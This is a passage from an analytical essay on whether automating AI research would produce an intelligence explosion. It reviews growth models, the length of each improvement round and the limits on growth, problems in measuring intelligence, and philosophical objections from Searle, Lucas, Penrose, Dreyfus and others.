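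The worked case assumes that AI can never take over the first process. In practice, AI systems keep taking over new tasks, and the outcome depends on how fast they do so. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Karthik Tadepalli, 2026) models this. In the model, progress keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of chips only if both the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of work each chip does on those tasks grow fast enough. If only the work per chip grows, the remaining human tasks become the bottleneck. If only the share of tasks grows, the company has to spread the same AI workforce over more and more tasks. Progress can keep accelerating even though AI never takes over every task in the model.

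No one has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates the human share from METR's time horizons. Using the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. If people still did half of the work, one doubling would leave them with 20% and a second with 8%. At that rate, the share of tasks automated rises fast enough, with a return of 3.45 against a threshold of 1, but the return for work per chip is only 1.07. Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the range of published estimates, and both conditions held in 49% of the runs. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. He is more confident that work per chip is the tighter limit, as it was in 80% of the runs.

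This is a good answer to the claim that a few tasks that are hard to automate must stop the loop, but it assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. Deciding which experiment to run next might take a researcher only ten minutes, yet it is among the things AI does worst. If the tasks that resist automation are short ones that need judgement, AI may still be unable to do them when its time horizon is longer. The model also leaves out experimental compute, as Tadepalli says, so even a return well above 1 would not show that the loop could run on a fixed supply of chips.

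### Loops through chips, revenue and investment

The supply of chips would grow over several years, since AI could help design better ones and the money it earns could pay for more. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which research fields benefit from one another's discoveries and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research, along with 5% automation in other sectors, led to singular growth within six years.

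The result held despite bottlenecks as long as AI took over new tasks fast enough. Chan and colleagues, who describe AI automating both software and hardware research, add that nobody has data on which tasks will resist automation or how much those tasks would slow progress. The simulation shows that modest automation elsewhere could make a large difference once AI does all software research, but it gives no reason to expect that AI will reach that point.

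In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the strengths of the feedback loops add up, so several weak loops can together make progress accelerate by itself if their total exceeds 1. If each extra point of capability adds 9% to research, as estimated, the software loop has a strength of about 0.56. The loops that run through revenue, chips and data would then have to supply more than 0.44. We don't know whether they do, because the calculation needs five more elasticities that Cunningham and colleagues have not yet estimated.

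Such a loop already operates inside AI companies. Better models bring in more revenue, which companies spend on chips and data for the next models. Revenue at the major companies has about tripled each year, but outside investors still pay for much of their spending. The loop would therefore weaken if investors lost confidence or if the economy grew too slowly to finance ever-larger data centres.

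Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives rough odds that each loop could sustain acceleration without the others: 50% for software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. These are judgements supported by qualitative arguments. The loop rated most likely to sustain acceleration, chip production, has to wait for new factories. Including the hardware loops therefore strengthens the case that progress will eventually accelerate much more than the case that years of progress will fit into months.

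### A narrow acceleration

The feedback loop only requires AI to get better at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate while broad ones lag behind, and Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration in both.

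Their reasons follow from the bottlenecks. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, and progress on them needs little data from outside the computer. A narrow acceleration would probably extend to other work that a computer can check, including much of mathematics and software development. AI might solve famous mathematical problems and find promising new materials by simulation while making slow progress in fields where results are harder to check.

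A narrow acceleration might also be short, because AI systems that are excellent at tuning existing methods could use up the available gains without finding the new ideas needed for further progress. But it could also broaden. Cunningham and colleagues imagine a narrow system that, while trying to raise its benchmark scores, discovers how to learn from very few examples or how to keep learning after its release. Such a discovery would quickly improve its performance in other fields.

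Benchmarks consist largely of tasks with checkable answers, so an acceleration limited to such tasks would raise scores almost as much as a broad one. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to test the systems on work that a computer cannot grade.

### Experiments on the compute question

Companies could settle much of the dispute about experimental compute with randomised trials like the one Ho and Whitfill suggested. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying labour as well as computing power, and using AI agents as the labour because human researchers are expensive.

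A simple test would give some groups twice the agents, some twice the chips and some twice as much of both. If doubling the agents helped almost as much as doubling both, the agents' labour could largely replace experiments. If it hardly helped, the chips would be the bottleneck.

To decide between Whitfill and Wu's two calculations, a company would have to repeat the test on models of different sizes and see whether researchers need more computing power to make the same progress on larger ones. Its records could also help by showing whether the typical experiment has grown along with the largest training runs, and how often an idea that worked in a small test also worked at full scale.

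Chips that don't limit a team when it doubles in size might limit it when it grows a thousandfold. To test this, some groups should get ten or a hundred times as many agents on the same chips, which would be impractical with people.

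## How long each round of improvement takes, and where growth would stop

The equations behind the estimates of *r* treat improvement as continuous, as if each better algorithm enlarged the AI workforce as soon as it was discovered. In practice, developers work in rounds: they look for improvements, train a successor, and only then have better AI researchers for the next round. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time, a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. The chain reaction in Fermi's reactor grew slowly only because a few delayed neutrons lengthened the average generation time.

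Chan and colleagues leave generation time out of their calculation, in which each doubling of efficiency is quicker than the last and progress becomes ten times as fast within about 17 months. The third doubling takes 2.6 months, already less than a three-month training run, and the ninth takes about two weeks, so the later doublings leave no time to train a new model. If the series continued without limit, infinitely many doublings would be finished after 19 months.

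### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

A growth rule gives the speed of improvement, dA/dt, at each level of capability, *A*. Such rules are easiest to compare by how long each doubling of *A* takes. In the table, three rules start at *A* = 2, each scaled so that the first doubling takes a year.

| Speed of improvement proportional to | Years taken by successive doublings | Doublings completed after four years |
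|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 4 |
| A · log A | 1, 0.58, 0.42, 0.32, … | 15 |
| A² | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, … | infinitely many, all within two years |

The top row shows exponential growth. In the middle row, capability has doubled once after one year, three times after two, seven times after three and 15 times after four. This eventually outgrows every exponential, but capability is finite on any given date. Only the bottom row shows singular growth.

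In both of the faster cases, each doubling takes less time than the one before, but the times shrink at different rates. Under A · log A, they shrink roughly like the series 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The total of this series eventually passes any limit, because 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than 1/2, as do the next four terms, the next eight, and so on. Under A², the times shrink like the series 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which never adds up to more than 2.

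Most economic models of recursive self-improvement leave out the middle case, in which growth is faster than exponential but capability never becomes infinite in finite time. They make dA/dt proportional to *A* raised to some fixed power, as the Jones equation does once AI takes over all the research. With any power above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. If the power is 1.01 and the first doubling takes a year, each doubling takes 99.3% as long as the one before, and capability becomes infinite after about 145 years. Choosing this kind of equation therefore assumes that any faster-than-exponential growth reaches infinity in finite time.

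The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) reports in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that he found the same boundary by trying out equations on a computer. Bringing the power closer to 1 delayed the point where the solution became infinite but never removed it. An equation close to A · log A did remove it, and squaring the logarithm brought it back.

Ord suggests that if *A* is the number of AI researchers, and each becomes slightly more productive as the others share their results, total progress could be proportional to *A* · log *A*. But duplicated work or a growing shortage of ideas could easily cancel this small gain. In continuous models, then, growth that is faster than exponential but not singular is a narrow special case.

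### What changes when improvement comes in rounds

Suppose instead that every round takes exactly a year and adds *A*² to *A*. Starting from 2, capability rises to 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after four years. The continuous version of this rule reaches infinity in a finite time, but the version with yearly rounds never does, because by any given date the developers have completed a finite number of rounds, each adding a finite amount. This holds however large the gain per round, as long as the length of a round stays fixed. Under that condition, rising returns normally produce growth that is faster than exponential but stays finite at every date.

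A shrinking doubling time therefore doesn't show that growth is singular. In this case the average doubling time falls from 7.6 months in the first round to 1.1 months in the fourth, even though every round takes a year.

Ord proves that, even when rounds vary in length, capability reaches infinity by a finite date if and only if the round times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity. The round times need a finite total because otherwise only finitely many rounds would fit in before any given date. When the total is finite, infinitely many rounds finish by a finite date, and gains that add up to infinity carry capability past every level by then.

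Far exceeding one condition does not make up for failing the other. Ord imagines a loop in which the first round takes one unit of time, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, while each round multiplies capability by 2 to the power *A*. The gains are enormous, but growth is not singular because the round times have no finite total. In another loop, the *n*th round takes 1/*n*^1.01 units of time and adds only 1/*n* to capability. The gains keep shrinking, but growth is still singular because the rounds shorten fast enough that, if the first took one year, they would all fit into about 101 years.

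### Solomonoff's four years, with and without a floor

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) gives the classic example of shrinking rounds. Its digital researchers double the speed of computers in two years, then in one, then in half a year, and so on, so that speed approaches infinity at year four. The essay forecast self-improving AI sometime between 1991 and 2045.

The assumption that each doubling needs the same amount of research is generous. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), Moravec started from a similar assumption and called it "surely too optimistic", since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. He then weakened it to see when growth would no longer reach infinity in a finite time. Growth still did so if computer speed rose only with the square of accumulated knowledge, but it became exponential if speed rose in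 simple proportion to knowledge. Ord's theorem gives the reason. If the *n*th generation of machines is *n* times as fast as the first, the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their total grows without limit. If it is *n*² times as fast, they take 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which adds up to about 1.64.

None of these versions sets a minimum length for a round. The next table shows what happens to Solomonoff's case if every round takes at least three months.

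| Doublings completed | Speed of the digital researchers | Years elapsed with no floor | Years elapsed with a three-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 times | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 times | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 16 times | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 32 times | 3.88 | 4 |
| 6 | 64 times | 3.94 | 4.25 |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 3.996 | 5.25 |
| infinitely many | infinite | 4 | never |

With the floor, speed no longer becomes infinite at four years. From then on, it doubles every three months, which is ordinary exponential growth, but eight times as fast as at the start, when a doubling took two years. This is still an intelligence explosion in the ordinary sense, provided each round still brings a full doubling.

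The table also illustrates Ord's warning that whether growth is singular depends on the whole path, so no measurement over a finite period can settle it without strong assumptions about the rest. The two paths are identical for the first 3.75 years. An observer who saw each doubling take half as long as the last might confidently predict infinity at year four, and would be wrong if there were a floor. Pessimistic results are uncertain for the same reason, because weak returns over one period could be followed by strong ones later. Ord still counts an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as some evidence against it. He would add evidence on how the elasticity is changing and how far developers can shorten the rounds.

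### Ceilings, and the phases of an explosion

Feedback loops in AI research take very different amounts of time. According to Ord, designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, improving the main training process takes months, and improving a scaffold, the software that supplies a model's tools and instructions, takes seconds. The loops that take seconds can't produce an intelligence explosion by themselves, because they improve only a small part of the system. An agent that keeps rewriting its own scaffold would probably soon run out of useful changes unless someone also improved the model. Chan and colleagues add that researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and that hardware speed is limited. These are good reasons to expect a minimum time for each round of improvement, but they don't establish whether that minimum is three months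 or three days.

A floor limits how quickly capability can grow. A ceiling limits how high it can go, and Ord lists several places where one might lie:

- Intelligence itself has limits. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game that was stacked against it, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems.
- Resources are finite. Our solar system has one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and expanding beyond it would be slow.
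- The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- The best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible algorithm for the same computing power.
- Training data may lack much of what a system would need to learn, especially knowledge that people cannot easily put into words.

Growth could also stall before any of these limits because of a weakness in the AI that started it, or because the system became too large and complicated to improve. People who imagine an explosion ending in an all-knowing machine assume that it gets past every ceiling except the first. If it stops earlier, the resulting systems might be far better than people at some kinds of work and still have serious gaps. Explosions that began from different systems might also end at different levels.

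Ord combines the floor and the ceiling into a sequence of phases that he finds plausible. Capability first grows exponentially at the speed of human research. As AI takes over the work, the rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs. When the rounds cannot get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, now at machine speed, and then levels off as capability nears a ceiling. This sequence assumes that every round improves capability by the same proportion. If each round added only a fixed amount, growth after the acceleration would be linear.

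The exponential phase at machine speed could last for years. Forethought estimates that after full automation, software could still improve by between a millionfold and ten-quadrillionfold. A millionfold improvement is about 20 doublings, which would take five years at one doubling every three months. The top of the range would take 13 years. A minimum generation time could therefore affect the pace of growth long before software reached its limits.

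### How long a round takes now

Training is probably the longest step in the software loop, and it has been getting longer. Epoch AI examined 38 large language models released since 2020 and found that the time spent training the leading ones had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year. A longer run lets developers use more computation without more chips, but beyond some length they would do better to start later with better chips and algorithms. Epoch AI put the longest worthwhile run at about nine months and expected developers to reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029.

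Faster progress would lower this limit. Epoch AI's central figure of 8.6 months matches a simple rule in which the longest worthwhile run is one year divided by the combined yearly growth rate of algorithms and chips on a logarithmic scale. That rate is 1.4 if algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, the longest worthwhile run under this rule would be about one month. Developers would then have a strong reason to shorten their runs, although a one-month run uses only a third of the computation of a three-month run on the same chips.

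*Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which its publisher, Forethought, describes as a rough research note, estimates how much the need to shorten training runs would slow acceleration. In its median case, software has to double about five times before software progress is twice as fast. If developers must also train every new model from scratch, doubling the overall pace requires training to take half as long. They can achieve this by using one further doubling of training efficiency to train an equally capable model faster. The pace then doubles after six doublings of software instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. In an extreme case where one doubling would have been enough, two are needed, so retraining slows the fastest scenarios most.

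Retraining causes a much longer delay if automation arrives suddenly, before developers have shortened their training runs. Forethought also built a spreadsheet model that starts with software progress about ten times as fast as in early 2025. With mid-range assumptions, software in the model reaches infinity after five months without retraining, ten months if the first training run lasted 30 days, and 16 months if it lasted 100. Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to take less than ten months if training still takes about three months, unless other kinds of improvement are large.

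The infinity in these results comes from assuming that retraining is continuous and has no minimum length, an assumption Ord's theorem gives us reason to distrust. The comparison between the versions is more useful than the dates, and it suggests that the length of training runs when full automation arrives could change the timetable by many months.

Developers can also improve a model without training a new one. They can repeat the post-training stage, give the model better tools, or reduce the computing power it needs so that more copies run on the same chips. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, conclude that such workarounds might allow a runaway feedback loop even though training from scratch takes months. Nobody knows how much improvement they can provide. Rounds might take weeks if repeated post-training can deliver most of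 the gains in research ability, but if most of those gains need a new base model, the three-month step will determine how long each round takes.

Splitting a training run across more chips would also save time, but only until the chips spend too long exchanging data. Forethought's estimate of a 20% delay depends on splitting runs well enough to halve the training time whenever developers halve the computation.

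Release dates are a poor guide to the present generation time. In March 2025, Forethought put the gap between frontier models at one to two years, whereas Anthropic went from Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to Mythos Preview in April 2026. But a company may release several versions of one underlying model, or prepare several models at once. Ord proposes that governments require the leading companies to report their generation times, with separate figures for main training and post-training.

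Rounds in the hardware loop seem to be getting longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a best guess that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to the time between deciding on a project and finishing it. On that estimate, a trillion-dollar computing cluster would arrive around 2035, rather than around 2030 as current trends suggest. Singular growth requires the length of each round to shrink towards zero, so the hardware loop could not produce it while this pattern lasted.

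### How much each round would have to add

The generation time makes singular growth improbable, since that would require training, testing and computation to take almost no time. A takeoff within a few weeks is also hard to believe while new models still need months of training. Self-sustaining acceleration remains possible, but once rounds reach their minimum length, growth can keep accelerating only if each round brings a larger proportional gain than the last.

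Years of progress could still fit into months. Ord notes that running the human trajectory ten times as fast would bring a decade of progress every year without changing the shape of the curve. Whether rounds of a given length are short enough depends on how much each round adds. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year at the ordinary pace, three years of progress is a 27-fold gain. To achieve that in six months, a company with three-month rounds would need a 5.2-fold gain from each of two rounds, compared with about 1.3-fold in three months at the ordinary pace. A company with one-month rounds would need a 1.7-fold gain from each of six.

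## What follows from our limited understanding of intelligence, mind and consciousness

Each of these rounds improves algorithmic efficiency. A 27-fold gain, or three years of progress at the ordinary pace, might let a company run 27 times as many AI researchers on the same chips. How much more able it could make each researcher is much harder to estimate. Each could become 27 times as able if ability rose in proportion to efficiency, but only 2.7 times as able if ability doubled with every tenfold gain. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, partly because there is no agreed definition of "27 times as able".

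### Many definitions and no common scale

The AI researcher Marcus Hutter, in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), cites a collection of more than 70 definitions of intelligence. Which of two systems counts as more intelligent can depend on the definition used. Hutter favours defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Chollet, as Ord reports, argued in 2019 that intelligence is the ability to learn efficiently, so we should measure it by dividing what a system can do by the data, computing power and built-in knowledge it needed. If a program plays a new game superbly after ten million practice rounds and a person plays it decently after twenty, the program is better at the game, but on Chollet's view the person has shown more intelligence. Developers who add data and chips can therefore make a system more capable without making it more intelligent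 in his sense.

An IQ score only ranks a person against other people. The average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15, so someone who scores 130 is not 30% more intelligent than average. Intelligence may also be distributed quite differently among AI systems than among humans. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) notes that a rise from 50 to 55, which looks small on the human scale, might be a significant advance for a machine. Fewer than one person in ten billion would score 200, so IQ can't measure how far a superintelligence exceeds the best humans.

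A single score also hides uneven abilities. Some researchers have adapted a theory of human mental abilities to compare AI with a well-educated adult. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the systems of 2024 and 2025 have a "jagged" profile on this comparison. They are highly proficient in fields that depend on knowledge but have critical deficits elsewhere, notably in storing long-term memories. The paper also cautions that a test that works well on people may not measure the same thing in a machine. For example, a large vocabulary is much stronger evidence of an ability to learn easily in a person than in a model trained on a large part of the internet.

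*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) presents a more hopeful view of a common scale. It cites evidence that humans and AI systems tend to fail on the same tasks, provided researchers find a good measure of difficulty. A common scale would allow a fairer ranking, but it would not show how much moving up the ranking adds to AI research, which is what matters for a feedback loop.

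### Steady progress that looks like an explosion

Even when everyone agrees on what to measure, the choice of scale can turn steady progress into an apparent explosion. Ord's example is a system that makes fewer and fewer mistakes. One measure of its quality is reliability, the share of tasks it gets right. Another is the mean time between failures. Counted in tasks instead of hours, the two are related like this:

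| Share of tasks the system gets right | Average number of tasks per failure |
|---|---|
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 100% | infinite |

Suppose the failure rate starts at 10% and falls by one percentage point a month. Reliability then rises in a straight line and reaches 100% after ten months. The number of tasks per failure rises from 10 to about 11 in the first month, from 50 to 100 in the ninth, and to infinity in the tenth. A plot of tasks per failure alone would show faster-than-exponential growth heading for a singularity, although the system only stops making mistakes at that point.

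Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the hole's outer boundary. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from the coordinates he had used. The description also contains an infinity at the centre, which no change of coordinates removes.

METR's time horizon is rather like a mean time between failures. If, for simplicity, we assume that a model has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of a task, a 10% chance gives a 50% horizon of 6.6 hours, a 5% chance gives 13.5 hours, and a 1% chance gives 69 hours. A tenfold increase in the horizon can therefore come from cutting the hourly chance of a fatal mistake from 10% to 1%. This is valuable because people can leave the model alone for much longer, but it doesn't make the model ten times as intelligent. Even an ever-steeper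 horizon curve could come from a steady fall in errors on routine computer work. Ord adds that the horizon measures duration, not speed, so a rise towards infinity seems unlikely to bring a rapid fall in generation time.

Replacing a measure with its logarithm doesn't change whether growth is singular, because if one goes to infinity by a certain date, so does the other. It can change whether growth is faster than exponential. Reliability, by contrast, cannot exceed 100%, however high another measure climbs. Computational efficiency could similarly climb without a matching rise in performance. Ord points out that a system with unlimited effective computing power might still perform poorly where there is no clean way to score its answers, as in a narrow acceleration.

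Hutter gives a similar example from chess, in which perfect play counts as an intelligence of 1 and a program's intelligence, *I*, rises steadily from 0 to 1. If we measure intelligence by 1/(1 − *I*) instead, it goes to infinity as play approaches perfection. This is the formula behind the table above, with *I* in place of reliability. Hutter prefers the original scale for chess, since a program at 0.501 is only slightly better than one at 0.5.

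His general measure of intelligence also runs from 0 to 1. The maximum score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that makes the best possible decision in any situation but that no real computer could run. Hutter doesn't conclude that this upper limit rules out an explosion. People may be so far below the maximum that a climb towards it would look like an explosion to us. He doubts that we are already close to the maximum but says he can't exclude the possibility. Even near the maximum, a tiny difference in score might also decide every contest between two agents.

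These difficulties weaken the claim that years of progress could fit into months much less than the claim that machines will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. If AI systems reach a level in five weeks that human researchers would have taken a year to reach, that is true on any scale that ranks systems in the same order. The choice of scale matters only when we estimate when people would have reached that level, because a trend that is a straight line on one scale is a curve on another.

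### What an explosion would look like from inside and outside

Hutter also asks who would notice an explosion. He imagines a society of AI systems living in a simulated world on computers that keep getting faster. If the extra computing power speeds up the inhabitants and their surroundings equally, they notice no change except that the outside world seems to slow down. If it only adds inhabitants, no individual becomes more intelligent. The society as a whole might become more intelligent, as an ant colony seems cleverer than an ant, but Hutter sees no clear link between the number of people who take part in a decision and the quality of the decision.

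People outside would see the opposite. At first they could record what the inhabitants did and study it in slow motion, falling further behind all the time. Eventually they might not recognise it as intelligent, because an efficient society would compress its information, and perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from random noise. Hutter concludes that an explosion of speed need not be an explosion of intelligence, and that neither the inhabitants nor outsiders may be able to observe an intelligence explosion.

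That conclusion depends on the society being isolated from ours. But AI companies would be selling the results, and a patient doesn't have to follow the research behind a drug to find out whether it works. Hutter's distinction is more useful when the researcher speeds up and the surroundings do not. Such an agent can think longer about each observation but gets fewer observations per hour of thought. AI researchers who wait for experiments to finish on a fixed stock of chips would be in this position. Hutter suspects there is a limit to how good decisions based on limited information can get, though he admits that this is much less clear than the opposite case, where information is plentiful and thought is scarce.

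He also considers an intelligence explosion driven by software alone implausible, because an individual with limited computing power can only have limited intelligence, even with better algorithms. But that limit may be very high, so his argument rules out infinite growth without ruling out several years of progress on the chips that companies already own.

### Intelligence and techne

Much of what people can do comes from their tools. In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) distinguish intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems with the help of things such as technology. Human intelligence has changed little over recorded history, while techne has improved enormously. Techne also varies more from person to person. Jebari and Lundborg infer that if machines overtake human techne, they will probably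 do so over a prolonged period rather than in an explosion, and that human organisations could keep control of them.

Chess is consistent with this. A program first beat a person in a tournament game in 1967, and programs took another 30 years to improve from weak amateur to champion, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov. However, people wrote all those programs. The width of the human range measures how much machines have to improve, while the dispute about an intelligence explosion is over whether they will improve faster along the way.

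The history of techne also supports the other side, because it shows that problem-solving ability can grow enormously while individual intelligence stays the same. If AI systems can build tools for AI research faster than people can, their techne could rise quickly without any single system becoming more intelligent, much as in the labour explosion that Ord describes. Many AI research tools are programs, which can go into use immediately. A prolonged transition is more likely for research that depends on chip factories and laboratories.

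### Searle's Chinese room

Another set of doubts concerns whether a machine that behaves intelligently understands anything. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, a language he couldn't read. A rulebook in English tells him which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to others, based only on their shapes. The people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the symbols he hands out answers. The rules are so good that nobody can distinguish his answers from a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of the story. Searle argued that a computer running these rules as a program has nothing he lacks, so running a program can never be enough for understanding.

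A common answer is that the man is only part of a system, and the whole system, including the rulebook and scraps of paper, understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the answer say that two systems would share one head, and that only one of them reads English. The dispute is hard to settle because the two sides disagree on whether behaviour is any evidence of understanding.

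Searle regarded the brain as a machine, and wrote that "only a machine could think". In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he rejected the view that a computer would lack consciousness merely because it was made of transistors instead of neurons. He held that consciousness depends on whether a system has the brain's power to cause it, and he thought a program alone could not supply that power. He later added a second argument, which Preston sets out in a conference paper. Computation consists of manipulating symbols, and something is a symbol only because an observer treats it as one, not because of its physics. A computer that prints "4" after receiving "2 + 2" has added two numbers only in the sense that we interpret it that way.

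In 2014 Searle applied these ideas to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He wrote that superintelligent computers would have "literally speaking, no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency", and so would never set out to destroy us. He argued that Deep Blue did not really play chess, because it was conscious of nothing. He accepted that appropriate behaviour is enough "for many purposes", such as flying aeroplanes, driving cars and winning at chess, but he thought malice could not be real without consciousness.

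In *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (2014), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard replied that Searle had this backwards, because the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), a post from the AI safety organisation MIRI, gives the example of the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because of faulty code that had neither malice nor any other motive. The post also points out that Searle's review ignored passages in which Bostrom explicitly left open whether a superintelligence would have conscious experience.

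Searle concedes that a program could give the right answers without understanding them, and for an intelligence explosion the answers matter more than the understanding. Suppose the people outside the room ask how to train a better AI model, and the room's answers are as good as those of the best researchers. A company that followed them would get a better model whether or not anything in the room understood the question. A simulated researcher can write a real training program, even though, as Searle once remarked, nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched. Chalmers had made the same reply in general terms when he defined intelligence by behaviour so that his argument would not depend on consciousness.

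But Searle's thought experiment gives no reason to believe that anyone can write a program that does research as well as people do. He assumed that the rulebook existed so that he could show what would still be missing. MIRI's post also grants that a machine may need something like human consciousness to match our planning, because nobody knows what consciousness does in the brain, if anything. If so, unconscious machines would perform worse at certain tasks, and tests of their work would show it.

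### Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

Unlike Searle, the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that machines face a limit on what they can do. He relied on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel had published thirty years earlier. The theorem applies to any consistent set of axioms and rules that is rich enough for arithmetic and that a computer could apply. Gödel showed how to construct, for each such set, a statement *G* that amounts to "these rules cannot prove *G*". If the rules proved *G*, they would prove something false. So they can't prove it, which makes *G* true.

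Lucas argued that a machine bound by those rules can never prove *G*, while a human who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that it is true. The same applies to any other machine, since each has a *G* of its own. Lucas concluded that the human mind is not a machine. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), and proposed that the brain uses quantum processes that no computer can reproduce.

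The usual objection is that the human has proved less than Lucas supposed. *G* is true only if the rules are consistent. We may be confident that a simple set of rules is consistent, but we have no way of checking a set as complicated as a human mind or a large AI model. We can prove only that *if* the rules are consistent, *G* is true, and the machine can prove that too. People also contradict themselves, and Gödel's theorem does not apply to an inconsistent reasoner.

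The computer scientist William Rapaport (2022) stresses in *Will AI Succeed?* that computability is a mathematical notion, so only a logical or mathematical proof could establish that some part of thought is beyond computers. Lucas and Penrose tried to give one, which makes their argument more precise than most in this debate. But even if their argument succeeded, computers could still do a very large range of research. Nobody has shown that designing a better training method requires recognising the truth of statements like *G*.

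Chalmers also replies that superintelligence doesn't have to come from an ordinary computer. If the brain uses special quantum processes, engineers might one day build devices that use them too. This reply defends his conclusion, but not a software-driven intelligence explosion. If Penrose were right and good research needed those processes, the self-improvement loop would first require a new kind of hardware.

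### Tacit skill and complex systems

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the AI of his time in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Most researchers then tried to write down the facts and rules that an intelligent person uses. Dreyfus argued that experts rely instead on skill, which depends on having a body, on long practice, and on a background of common sense too large to list. A skilled driver changes gear without consulting rules, and a chess master sees at a glance which moves deserve attention. This, too, is an argument about what machines can do, and the history of AI largely supports what he said about hand-written rules.

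Today's models do not depend on such rules. A neural network learns from examples and can acquire skills that nobody has put into words, such as recognising faces and promising chess positions. Dreyfus came to think that neural networks avoid part of his criticism, though he doubted that, without human bodies and needs, they would generalise as people do. Chalmers's reply to Lucas and Penrose also applies to Dreyfus's argument, since a brain that doesn't follow explicit rules may still be a mechanism that engineers can copy.

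Part of Dreyfus's objection still applies to AI research. Experienced researchers often can't explain why an experiment looks promising, and what they never write down can't appear in the training data. In Anthropic's own tests, AI systems were still weak at choosing the next step whenever the human researcher was already doing well. The gap could close if AI systems develop this judgement through practice, as people do. The objection is a reason to expect them to acquire it late, but not to expect that they never will.

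In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith go further and argue that general machine intelligence is impossible. They regard human intelligence as a capacity of a complex system, meaning one that keeps changing its own parts and rules, depends on its context and never settles into a fixed pattern. They argue that no mathematical model can predict such a system well enough to reproduce what it does. In their view, learning from data does not help, because the system keeps changing and its past behaviour is therefore not a fair sample of its future. Since a computer can only run mathematical models, they conclude that it can't have human intelligence. Open-ended conversation is a central example in their argument.

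If this were right, an intelligence explosion could not begin. The weak step is the inference that a machine can't match what the brain achieves unless we can model the brain. Developers don't have to predict what a particular person will say next year to build a program that gives useful answers. Today's language models hold long conversations on almost any subject without containing a model of the brain, although Landgrebe and Smith would deny that this amounts to real mastery of language. Weather is a complex system too, and computers can usefully forecast it several days ahead.

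Their point about data is stronger. An intelligence explosion would take AI systems into areas with no earlier research to learn from, where habits learned from past research may fail. Human researchers have the same problem and deal with it by running experiments. AI systems can do so too, but they would need chips and time to run them. On this reading, the argument is a reason to expect each round to take longer, but it doesn't show that the rounds must stop.

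### Consciousness as a property of living things

The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues, most fully in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), that consciousness probably depends on being alive. The brain constantly predicts and regulates the state of the body to keep it alive, and in his account, feelings and the sense of self arise from this process. A brain's activity and physical structure also keep altering each other, so it has no software that could be separated from it and run elsewhere. Seth therefore considers consciousness unlikely in current kinds of AI, but more plausible in systems that come to resemble living things.

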